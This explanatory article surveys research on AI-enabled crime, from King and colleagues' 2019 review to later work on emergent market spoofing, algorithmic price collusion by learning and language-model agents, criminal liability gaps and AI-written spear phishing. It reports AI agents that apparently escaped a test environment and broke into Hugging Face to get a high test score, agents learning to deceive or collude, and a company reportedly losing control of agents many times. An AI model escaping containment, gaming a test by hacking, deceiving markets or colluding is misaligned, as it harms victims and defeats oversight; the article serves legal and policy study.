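# Thomas C. King on AI-enabled crime and how to counter it

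## Thomas C. King and the study of AI crime

Thomas C. King is a computer scientist from London and the lead author of *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), a review of the academic literature on how artificial intelligence might be involved in crime and what could be done about it. King wrote it at the University of Oxford with Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. They use the term "AI crime" for offences in which AI plays an essential part. A person may use AI as an instrument, for example to write thousands of fraudulent messages, each tailored to its recipient, or the AI system may perform the forbidden act itself, even if nobody wanted it to.

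An AI system that breaks the law by itself poses a difficulty for lawyers because most serious offences require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and courts normally expect both in the same person. Software that learns and acts with some independence can separate the act from the state of mind.

### Career

According to the curriculum vitae in his doctoral dissertation, *Governing Governance* (2016), King began a computer science degree at King's College London in 2008. He paused it after two years to work as a software developer and architect for the bank UBS, returned a year later, and graduated with first-class honours and the college's prize for the best computer science dissertation of 2012. He then spent four years at TU Delft in the Netherlands. According to his page at Delft, he researched legal rules that govern how other legal rules are designed, such as a constitution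 that limits what a parliament may enact.

In September 2016, a few weeks before he defended his dissertation, King moved to Lancaster University as a senior research associate. By February 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in the Digital Ethics Lab of the Oxford Internet Institute, working on the ethical and social implications of AI. That month the institute announced that he had won the 2018 Herbert Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gives the award to early-career scholars whose research, according to its notice, is "likely to reshape debates" where the two fields meet.

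### What counts as an AI crime

King and colleagues used existing definitions of crime and AI. They defined a crime as any act or omission punishable under English criminal law. They chose English law to have something concrete to work with, and expected the analysis to apply to any jurisdiction that defines crime similarly.

King and colleagues took their definition of AI from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the founding document of the field. In it, John McCarthy and his co-authors set themselves the problem of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This defines AI by outcomes and does not imply that the machine thinks, and King and colleagues were firm that it doesn't. On their account, AI offers a "reservoir of smart agency on tap", a supply of capable action that anyone can draw on for good or bad ends. They called a system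 that supplies it an artificial agent, meaning software or a robot that acts and adapts with some independence from its makers.

The definition's requirement that AI be "essential" means that an offence is an AI crime only if it would probably not have happened without AI, even if someone could in principle have committed it without AI. King and colleagues compared this to travel between Paris and Rome, for which transport is essential even though one could walk. AI need not be sufficient for the crime, since most crimes need other ingredients as well. Using AI to investigate or prevent an offence does not make it an AI crime.

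Smuggling cocaine by unmanned submarine counts as AI crime if the vessel plans its route and steers itself, but not if a smuggler steers it by remote control, because then no AI is involved. King and colleagues' evidence nonetheless includes remote-controlled submarines that US law enforcement had seized, which fall outside their own definition.

Even for the self-steering vessel, it is unclear whether AI was essential to the crime. Smugglers used crewed submarines before, and they would probably have shipped the cocaine without AI. AI was essential if the crime is described as this voyage, with no crew for the police to arrest, but probably not if it is described as the trafficking of this cocaine. King and colleagues did not settle which description to use. The test works better for frauds that would take too much labour to commit by hand, and for acts that a program learns without instruction.

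### How the authors searched the literature

In October 2017, King and colleagues searched Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. They began with a broad query that paired terms for AI with terms for crime. It mostly returned papers on using AI to prevent crime or enforce the law, and few on AI as a means or cause of crime.

So they turned to Archbold, the standard reference book for criminal practitioners in the United Kingdom, which devotes a chapter to each area of crime. For each area they combined its name and some synonyms ("homicide" and "stalking" for offences against the person, say) with terms for AI and robots and with the word "ethics". They then kept only material on acts that met three conditions:

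- plausibility: the act had occurred, or probably would occur, with existing technology;
- uniqueness: it required AI as an essential factor;
- domestic criminality: national law made it a crime, which excluded war crimes and other international offences.

They went through the remaining articles passage by passage, noting the area of crime, the threat and any proposed solution. Finally, they searched by hand for further papers that agreed or disagreed with their findings.

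Five areas yielded results: financial and commercial crime, including insolvency; illegal drugs; offences against the person, such as harassment and torture; sexual offences; and theft, fraud, forgery and personation (posing as someone else). Nine others yielded nothing significant: money laundering, conspiracy, criminal damage, weapons offences, motoring offences, crimes against the state, and offences against public order, public morals and public justice.

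A search like this can show which crimes scholars had worried about by autumn 2017, but it is a poor guide to how much they worried about each one. Google Scholar accounts for 250 of the 290 results in the five productive areas, 50 for each, because King and colleagues always stopped at the first 50. Scopus and Web of Science supplied the other 40, including 20 Scopus results on drugs, and the remaining two databases supplied none. The paper does not report how many articles remained after filtering.

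The requirement that a paper mention ethics probably mattered more. The search would have missed a computer science paper that described a new attack without discussing ethics, and this may be one reason why it found nothing in so many areas. Hacking is the conspicuous example, since none of the fourteen areas is called computer misuse, although King and his co-authors discussed malware and automated hacking elsewhere in the paper. They warned that a concern missing from the literature may still belong in the study of AI crime.

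A literature search cannot measure how often AI crime happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes documented criminal uses of AI, including using cloned voices to trick people into transferring money, but notes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such crimes remain limited.

King and colleagues called their paper the first systematic, interdisciplinary literature analysis of AI crime. In February 2018, two months before they submitted their manuscript, Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that covers much of the same ground, from automated phishing to drone attacks. Brundage's group worked from an expert workshop and from scenarios, and sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. They considered only deliberate misuse, which excluded offences that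 no human intended, and did not search the literature by a stated procedure. King and colleagues' claim therefore holds if "systematic" means a search with a stated method and filters, but they were not the first to survey the dangers.

### Four threats and five gaps

The authors identified four concerns in this material that recur across areas of crime. Emergence is behaviour that agents develop through learning or interaction and that their designers did not specify or expect, as when trading programs in a simulated market learned to place deceptive orders. Liability is the concern that a criminal act may occur without any human having the guilty mind that existing law requires. Monitoring covers the difficulty of tracing an act to a perpetrator, keeping pace with very fast systems, and following activity across platforms. Psychology concerns AI's effect on people's minds, such as gaining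 a victim's trust or (more speculatively, as the authors admitted) making an offence seem normal to the offender. Financial crime raised three of the four concerns, more than any other area, while sexual offences and theft raised one each.

The paper closes with a research agenda in five parts: areas, dual use, security, persons and organisation.

Under "areas," King and colleagues listed crimes that scholars had barely studied. Only one paper dealt with AI in interrogation, and it was mainly about liability. Researchers had observed emergent market manipulation only in simulations. Social engineering by AI, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, looked plausible but lacked real-world evidence.

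King and his co-authors found nothing on homicide or terrorism in the literature, which they considered notable given weaponised drones and self-driving vehicles. The absence of homicide does reflect what ethically minded scholars were writing, because the search terms included "homicide", "murder" and "manslaughter". The absence of terrorism is weaker evidence, because "terrorism" was not among the terms listed for the five productive areas. The study also excluded war-related crimes, and so much of the debate on autonomous weapons, which probably contains most of the writing on machines that kill.

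Dual use means that a technology built for legitimate purposes can also be used for crime. King and colleagues feared that criminals would misuse AI and that society would then react with rules so strict that it lost the benefits. They pointed to a machine-learning study that sorted photographs of men by sexual orientation. Its source code and trained model were kept private because of the danger, and other scientists could not reproduce the result. King and colleagues were unsure whether such restrictions work, since outsiders may rebuild a technology that its makers have withheld or fitted with safeguards.

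King and colleagues disagreed with Brundage's group, who had called AI one of the best hopes for defending against automated hacking. They accepted that AI could defend as well as attack. They described the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a tipping point, because seven AI systems found and patched their own weaknesses while probing those of their rivals. But they warned that over-reliance on AI can be counterproductive, and asked for research into alternatives that put people and social factors first.

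The evidence for that warning is thin and comes mostly from work on fraud and social media. Executives who know how detection software works can adapt their fraud to escape it, and a detector trained on known bots may miss more evasive ones. Neither finding is about hacking, and both show that offenders adapt to a defence, which they also do when the defence contains no AI. By contrast, the European police agency Europol, a United Nations crime research institute and the security company Trend Micro supported using AI in a joint report of November 2020. In *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, Riehle writes that they saw a strong need to use AI to fight crime and also called for secure ways of designing it.

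The last two parts of the agenda, persons and organisation, deal with offenders. King and colleagues asked for long-term studies of the educational, geographical and cultural backgrounds of perpetrators, victims and well-meaning developers, to predict how people come together to commit AI crime. They also asked which criminal groups would take it up. Drug cartels have the money and structure to do so. Criminals also buy single services from one another in loosely organised dark web markets, which AI could enlarge by reducing the skill a crime requires. King and colleagues searched three such markets for the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" and found nothing. They rightly gave this little weight, because a seller could offer the same thing under another name.

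### Reception and rival classifications

Criminologists differ in how much attention they give the paper. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls it "seminal" and credits King and colleagues with introducing the term "AI crime". He defines the term more loosely than they did, as the use of AI for unlawful purposes, whereas their definition covers only criminal offences to which AI is essential. Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, reviews AI as tool, target and potential offender, but does not list the paper among the key sources. This may be because Tong gave most weight to work from 2020 onwards, and King and colleagues put their paper online in February 2019.

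Later authors have mostly replaced the sorting by legal offence with other schemes. Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, a primer for criminologists, sorted crimes by the role of the AI, into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Crimes against AI include corrupting the data from which a system learns, or feeding it inputs designed to fool it. King and colleagues had no such class, and touched on AI as a target mainly through Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Hayward and Maas also wrote about how AI is changing policing and surveillance, which King and colleagues had set aside. Tong borrows the primer's vocabulary, and a Brazilian journal published a Portuguese translation of it in 2026.

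Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter reused King and colleagues' main title, *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, for a 2022 review that starts from the vulnerabilities of AI models. They separated malicious abuse of AI from malicious use. Abuse covered integrity attacks, unintended outcomes, algorithmic trading and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Use covered social engineering, misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. Hacking was not in King and colleagues' list of areas. The review also included misinformation, though much of it is legal, and autonomous weapons, though King and colleagues had left out war crimes.

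The three schemes differ in how they classify a trading program that learns, without instruction, to mislead the market. King and colleagues treat this conduct as a financial offence that raises problems of emergence, liability and monitoring. Hayward and Maas treat it as a crime by AI. Blauth and colleagues would presumably classify it as abuse, under algorithmic trading or unintended outcomes. These classifications are compatible, but the first would be most useful to a prosecutor, because it names the offence, and the last to a security engineer.

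Campedelli objects that much of the literature treats AI as a tool, with humans directing the crime and profiting from it, and that the work he cites on criminal uses dates from before generative AI. The objection about dates is fair to King and colleagues, whose search predates today's language models and who thought bots' conversational skills too limited for long-term manipulation. The objection about tools fits them less well, because they wrote a lot about acts that nobody had planned. Campedelli proposes to separate three kinds of machine behaviour. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, even where no formal rule forbids it. Unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, such as a privacy regulation. Criminal behaviour falls under the criminal law.

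In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) drop the word "crime" for systems that act on their own. They cite King and colleagues' early work mapping the field, but argue that "crime" implies intent and culpability, which such systems lack. King and colleagues also denied that artificial agents have intentions or can bear liability. This creates a difficulty for their definition, under which an AI crime must be an offence that English law punishes, because market manipulation, on the account they relied on, requires an intention to deceive. If a program learns to manipulate prices and no human intended it, the act may cause harm and distort the market without being an offence, and so would not strictly be an AI crime.

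## Crimes by AI systems that no human intended

### False orders in a simulated market

In 2016, Martínez-Miranda and two other computer scientists published a simulation in which a trading program learned on its own to manipulate a market. As King and colleagues describe it, trading agents learned by reinforcement, trying out actions in the market and repeating the ones that made money. While exploring, an agent placed false orders. These were profitable, so it placed more of them until they became its strategy.

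Traders call this spoofing. A large buy order makes demand look stronger than it is, so other traders raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the order. A person who does this on purpose commits market manipulation, but nobody had told the agent to mislead anyone.

Designers often want emergent behavior. King and colleagues give the example of a swarm of robots that developed its own ways of gathering waste from a few simple rules. The trading agent found its strategy in much the same way. Deception only had to be profitable and among the actions available to the agent.

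The simulation shows that a developer can't prevent manipulation just by leaving it out of the instructions. It can't show how well the strategy would work against real traders, who have met spoofing before and may ignore suspicious orders.

### High prices without an agreement

Price-fixing could emerge too. The legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke argued that pricing programs could keep prices high even if no firm ever proposed it to another. Their argument, as King and colleagues set it out, has four steps:

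- each seller can see its rivals' prices at once;
- each has software that instantly matches a rival's price cut;
- all the sellers know this about one another;
- a seller therefore gains nothing by cutting its price, so nobody cuts.

Suppose two shops each buy an item for £1.00, sell it for £1.50 and have 100 customers a day. Each earns £50 a day. If one cuts its price to £1.40 and the other takes a day to match it, the first shop gets all 200 customers and earns £80 that day, then £40 a day afterwards. If the other shop matches the cut instantly, the first shop never gets the extra customers, and its earnings drop from £50 to £40 a day.

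Some steps in this argument are more secure than others. Prices are usually visible in online retail and at petrol stations, but not where firms negotiate each sale or send discounts to individual customers. Instant matching is technically easy, but a large seller may not want to match a small one, because it would lose margin on all its customers to win back a few. The conclusion that a cut gains nothing assumes that lower prices attract few new buyers. In the example, a cut would raise a shop's profit even after its rival matched it if each shop then had more than 125 customers a day.

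The most demanding step is common knowledge, which requires each seller to know that the other will match, to know that the other knows this, and so on. Ezrachi and Stucke suggested that algorithms can reach the same outcome without it, by trial and error. This replaces an assumption about what the sellers know with a prediction about how programs learn, which experiments can test.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested algorithmic collusion in financial trading. In their model, several speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. Heavy trading reveals this information through the price, so the speculators earn the most as a group if they all trade cautiously, although each is tempted to trade more. Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple kind of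 reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent.

They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading to obscure the price, the programs learned to trade cautiously until the price moved suspiciously far, and then to trade aggressively, which punished any program that had abandoned caution. The other way was through a learning flaw that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, in which a program gives up on a strategy too early, after some bad luck, and doesn't return to it. If every program abandons aggressive trading for this reason, all of them profit.

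The financial commentator Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues used variants of the word "collusion" 322 times while denying that any agreement existed. The objection is strong against over-pruning, where the programs only share a bias, but weaker against the punishment strategy, which has the same effect as a cartel agreement even though nobody made one.

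Q-learning programs are not very practical for setting real prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models avoid much of these problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested pricing agents built on language models in simulated markets with few sellers, and the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

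Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars. That concern is close to the last step of Ezrachi and Stucke's argument, and a language model has presumably learned it from text about business rather than from losing money. Agents can also collude without matching prices. In the experiments in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided up the market.

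Existing competition law is poorly suited to these cases. The English cartel offence requires a person to agree with others on an arrangement such as price-fixing, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Two firms whose programs separately learned to keep prices high have done neither. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a harder case, in which AI agents from two competitors interact and collude on price without either firm's knowledge. This case is harder because the programs have made something like an agreement with each other.

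### The missing guilty mind

Lawyers call the forbidden act or omission the *actus reus* and the mental state that an offence requires the *mens rea*. Some offences require intention, while others require knowledge or recklessness. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning they were aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal, though not necessarily of the law.

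When a person intends an offence and a machine carries it out, that person can be blamed. But if the machine does something that its developer and user neither intended nor foresaw, there may be no mens rea. The actus reus is also in doubt, because the act must normally be voluntary, and scholars disagree about whether a machine can act voluntarily.

King and colleagues cite the legal scholar Williams, who pointed out that the less people know about what a machine-learning system is doing, the more easily they can deny liability for it. This gives developers a reason not to examine their systems too closely.

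The Law Commission gives an example based on section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. In the example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements, and makes such statements to investors without any employee reading them.

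The AI system is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The company did not know of the false statements, because nobody checked. The company was reckless only if it knew the system might send false statements and took that risk unreasonably. If it had tested the system carefully and the risk looked remote, a prosecutor might also fail to prove recklessness, and then nobody would be guilty.

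However, recklessness limits what a company gains by not checking what its system does, because the company can know that the system might lie without knowing about any particular lie. Each published experiment in which agents deceive or collude makes it harder for a company to say it never considered the possibility.

The Law Commission also points out that such a gap is a defect only if leaving the particular harm unpunished defeats the purpose of the criminal law. People already cause some harm for which nobody is criminally responsible.

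### Tay and the automated interrogator

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned abuse from Twitter users, sent obscene and inflammatory tweets to a feminist activist. Some offensive bot behavior isn't criminal, and harassment in English law requires at least two incidents against a person. Critics blamed Microsoft for releasing a learning chatbot on a platform with a well-known harassment problem, while others could blame the users who misused it. Microsoft didn't intend the abuse, and even if the tweets met the legal threshold, it would be hard to prove that any one user intended them, because each supplied only part of what Tay learned.

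Automated interrogation is a more serious but hypothetical case. Researchers have built a prototype robotic guard for the US border that tries to detect deception. McAllister, who wrote the only paper on AI interrogation that King and colleagues found, argued that a more capable system might learn to torture. It could discover, for instance, that imitating the voice of someone the prisoner knows produces answers. In English law, torture requires a public official to inflict severe pain or suffering intentionally. If the system found the method by itself, the official who switched it on might not have intentionally inflicted the suffering.

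McAllister also thought such a system could make torture more tempting. Prisoners would expect no mercy from a machine and might give in sooner, and officials would be emotionally and physically removed from what happened. But experienced interrogators report that torture is generally a poor way to get information. If designers rewarded the system for confessions, it would therefore be more likely to inflict pain than if they rewarded it for information that later proved true.

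Both cases involve what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. For an interrogation system, the contributors include the operator, the developers and the lawmakers who allowed it. Commercial AI may involve even more people. The Law Commission lists data collection, model training, building software around the model, adapting it to a task, testing, release and monitoring as separate stages, and a different company in a different country may carry out each one.

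Civil courts have dealt with long supply chains. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer bottle, they made the producer liable instead of the retailer. But criminal courts can't simply assign liability to whoever is best placed to pay or take out insurance.

### Who should be liable

King and colleagues found four models of liability in the literature, three in the legal scholar Hallevy's work and one, command responsibility, in McAllister's.

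**Direct liability** treats the artificial agent as the offender and attributes the mental state to it. Hallevy argued that the way AI systems analyse information parallels human understanding, and courts already attribute employees' mental states to companies. But companies, unlike AI systems, are legal persons. An AI system also can't contest a guilty verdict, and convicting it alone would let the people behind it escape liability. The Law Commission discusses legal personality for AI as a potentially radical reform, which current systems may not be advanced enough to justify. The reform would also require some way to sanction a system that offended, as Legal Futures reports in *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. Whittaker's *Future Law Reform* lists the ten new projects that the Commission announced in September 2025. One is on product liability,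 but none is on criminal liability for AI.

**Perpetration-by-another** treats the AI system as an instrument and requires that the programmer, manufacturer or user intended the offence. It works well for cases where a person builds a bot to defraud people. To make intention easier to prove, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that designers make agents refuse criminal orders unless the user explicitly overrides the refusal. The model doesn't cover emergence, because in those cases the human did not intend the offence.

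Under **command responsibility**, a doctrine from military law, an officer is liable for subordinates' crimes if the officer knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. King and colleagues give the mental standard as knowledge, but "should have known" is closer to negligence, which makes the model more useful for emergent behaviour than a knowledge standard would be. The model suits armies and police forces, which have a chain of command. McAllister doubted that it would still work as programming became more complex and relationships between people and robots became closer.

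Under **natural-probable-consequence** liability, developers or users are liable, even if they did not intend the harm, when it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions and they negligently or recklessly exposed others to the risk. Of the four models, this one most directly addresses unintended market manipulation. An obvious objection is that designers, by definition, do not expect emergent behaviour.

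The Law Commission's discussion of civil negligence offers a partial answer. If a household robot injures a baby, its makers can be liable even if nobody foresaw why it would do so, as long as it was foreseeable that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child. They can still escape liability if they took all reasonable precautions, so much depends on what counts as reasonable. Too low a standard would let reckless companies escape liability, but too high a standard might lead developers to abandon systems that would have been safer than people. Williams raised the further difficulty that it may be unclear which programmer wrote the code responsible, or whether the behaviour came from the original code or from what the system learned later.

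Strict liability avoids all this by dropping the requirement of fault, so whoever deploys the agent is liable for what it does. This is familiar from product liability, where the usual result is compensation. In criminal law, it means that the state may condemn someone who did nothing wrong, and Williams argued that the state is entitled to condemn people only if they had mens rea. McAllister thought that, for grave offences, a compromise with a lower fault threshold could lead to a penalty too light for the victim and still too heavy for a defendant who was barely at fault. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to fines and compensation than to prison.

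In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose dealing with crimes by AI systems without assigning blame. They define a "hard AI crime" as a harm for which no human or machine can legitimately be punished, such as market manipulation by a trading agent whose designer did their best to prevent it. In *Crimes without criminals* (2025), they define it more fully as harmful activity that no human planned or could foresee. They argue that a machine that can't deserve punishment may still respond to it if its designers make it count sanctions as losses.

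Nerantzi and Sartor draw on the economic theory of crime, which treats an offence as worthwhile if the gain is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. If spoofing earns £1,000 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the agent's calculations must include a sanction of more than £20,000 to deter it. This could work for offences that designers can define in advance. But an agent that takes the chance of detection into account can also gain by reducing it, so a badly designed deterrent could teach it to hide its offences.

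Researchers on a project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law combine deterrence with human liability. They would punish only people who fail to build a mechanism for legal compliance into their AI agents, or who delegate to them carelessly. They also hold that AI agents may commit crimes intentionally while remaining blameless, as young children can. King and colleagues denied that such systems have intentions at all. Both groups agree that the machine should not be punished. The compliance mechanism also raises problems of AI system design.

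### Simulation as a licensing test

Regulators could also look for dangerous behaviour before an agent reaches the public. King and colleagues describe a proposal by Cliff and Northrop for a financial regulator to act as a certification authority. Developers would submit new trading algorithms, and the regulator would run them in a simulated market alongside many others before allowing them to trade. A company's own tests might miss harm that arises only when its algorithm interacts with a competitor's. Private companies could help to pay for the simulator as a common good.

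Simulation could also help investigators learn the signs of a crime. If simulated agents learn to spoof, investigators can look for similar patterns of orders in real trading data. Even then, linking many orders to a single trader takes a lot of work, and some researchers think that manipulative algorithms may be impossible to detect in practice. Investigators who monitor only one market may also miss a scheme that begins on social media, such as a bot campaign to inflate a share price.

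Neither use of simulation yields reliable forecasts, because markets are chaotic and small differences at the start can lead to very different results. If prices crash in one simulated run out of a thousand, the regulator learns that the algorithm can contribute to a crash under those conditions, but the real chance of a crash may not be one in a thousand. A thousand runs without a crash would not prove the algorithm safe either. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a few harmless-looking words can change how a pricing agent behaves. If so, a licence for the agent would have to cover its instructions too, and its owner might need a new test after every edit.

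### The break-in at Hugging Face

Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion on 16 July 2026 and reported it to law enforcement. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but did not know whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were its own. They had escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, no human had directed the attack, and the agents had broken in to get a high test score.

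The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute. But the Act requires intent, and the Mondaq commentary argues that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may have no clear-cut answer.

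Direct liability fails here because the agents are not legal persons, and perpetration-by-another fails unless someone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Command responsibility depends on what the company knew. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that for weeks beforehand OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it knew, but if it missed them, one can say at most that it should have known.

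Natural-probable-consequence liability fits the allegations best. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But this liability still requires an underlying offence, and a hacking law that requires intent does not cover careless testing. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya identified a similar gap in the United Kingdom, where the relevant Act dates from 1990. It asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm should be an offence.

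Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a civil suit against the company on 16 November. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had misled the public, that its practices were a public nuisance, and that it had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties. Because the suit is civil, nobody would go to prison. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

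An earlier civil suit tests the liability gap more directly. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, accusing it of accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing access to them, "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, the suit relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that prevents developers and users of AI from defending themselves on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That law removes a defence but doesn't establish a guilty mind, so the nonprofit would presumably still have to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

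## Crimes that people commit with the help of AI

When someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime, there is little doubt that somebody had a guilty mind. The difficulty is noticing the crime and identifying the culprit. King and colleagues called this the threat of monitoring and divided it into three problems.

The first is attribution, or tracing an act to a person. If a bot or a vehicle can work for weeks without instructions, its owner can stay far from the crime, and there may be no messages between owner and machine for the police to find.

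Monitors also have to keep up with the speed and scale of what they watch. A social media company can hire experts to spot fake accounts, but making a new bot costs far less than paying an expert to expose it. Detection software is cheaper, but bot makers respond by making their bots behave more like people, for example by having them post when people are usually awake.

Finally, some crimes span more than one system. In *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (2009), Bilge, Strufe and colleagues wrote a program that copied a person's profile to a social network where that person had no account. It then sent friend requests to the person's friends who used both networks. According to King and colleagues, this fooled more people than copying a profile within one network, where friends might notice two accounts with the same name. At the time, Twitter removed cloned profiles only when someone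 reported them, and a victim who doesn't use Twitter is unlikely to see the clone.

### Fraud: gathering personal data

King and colleagues described identity fraud in two phases. The criminal gathers personal data, then uses it to forge an identity and convince a bank to make a payment. AI could help gather the data through fake friendships, conversation and phishing.

A user who accepts a friend request may reveal their location, telephone number and relationship history to the new friend. King and colleagues reported that social bots had exploited 30–40% of users in one set of experiments, and 60% of users who shared a mutual friend with the bot in another. These users accepted the request and exposed their data, but "exploited" does not mean that they lost money. Graham Cluley's *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users* describes an experiment with the same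 60% figure, in which the bots gathered 46,500 email addresses and 14,500 home addresses.

These experiments are good evidence that people trust strangers online, but weaker evidence about AI, because a program needs very little intelligence to copy a profile and send friend requests.

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. King and colleagues cited research in which it worked four times as well as a generic approach, but someone has to research each target. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), Seymour and Tully automated this work with a neural network that wrote phishing tweets for particular Twitter users. Bisson's *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* gives the tweets' success rate as 30% to 66%.

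Two later experiments used language models to research people and write emails to them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested volunteers recruited mainly through universities. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment as part of a university's security training. Both measured how many recipients clicked a link.

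| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 | 7,741 |
| Generic emails | 12% | 3.9% |
| Emails personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Emails personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed on par with human experts, but the equal click rates don't show that AI can match a person who researches every target. The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to every recipient in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person based on a detailed profile. The groups were also small, at about 25 people each, so each 54% click rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, people did write individual emails, and they got more than twice as many clicks as the AI.

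The studies' different set-ups probably explain much of the difference in overall click rates. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and were expecting marketing emails. Czybik and colleagues gave their program only an email address. It searched the web for the address, read the first five results, and wrote the email with freely available models on the researchers' own computers. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, the participants knew they were in a study and had already received security training. Stronger models and less wary recipients could produce more clicks.

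In phishing, cost matters more than whether AI writes better than people. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised email at about 3 cents, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. To match that, a person whose emails get a 24.2% click rate would have to research and write each one for about 7 cents. Criminals can therefore afford to spear-phish people who weren't worth targeting before. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets.

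Personal details also undermine the usual advice to distrust impersonal messages. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails as less suspicious the more personalised they seemed. Czybik and colleagues recommend making personal information harder to link to an email address. But the people in their study who clicked most had only a low to medium amount of public information, so removing part of it may not help much. They also recommend including personalised attacks in training and limiting the damage after somebody clicks, both of which make sense whether or not AI wrote the email.

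### Fraud: forging an identity

For the second phase, King and colleagues pointed to voice synthesis. Adobe had developed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a 20-minute recording. The ethicist Oliver Bendel warned that criminals could use such software to impersonate a customer on a call to their bank or to open voice-activated locks. Credit card fraud requires even less impersonation, because a criminal who has the card details usually doesn't have to appear in person.

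The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count losses related to AI. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the bureau described scammers using AI to make social media profiles, identity documents, cloned voices, and videos of public figures or loved ones. King and colleagues foresaw something close to this, but they expected the forged identity to deceive a bank. Scammers who imitate a relative deceive the victim instead, who then makes the payment personally and passes every identity check.

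The FBI received 22,364 complaints that involved AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld, in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), puts losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, from more than a million complaints. Complaints that involved AI made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss was about $40,000 when AI was involved and at most about $21,000 overall.

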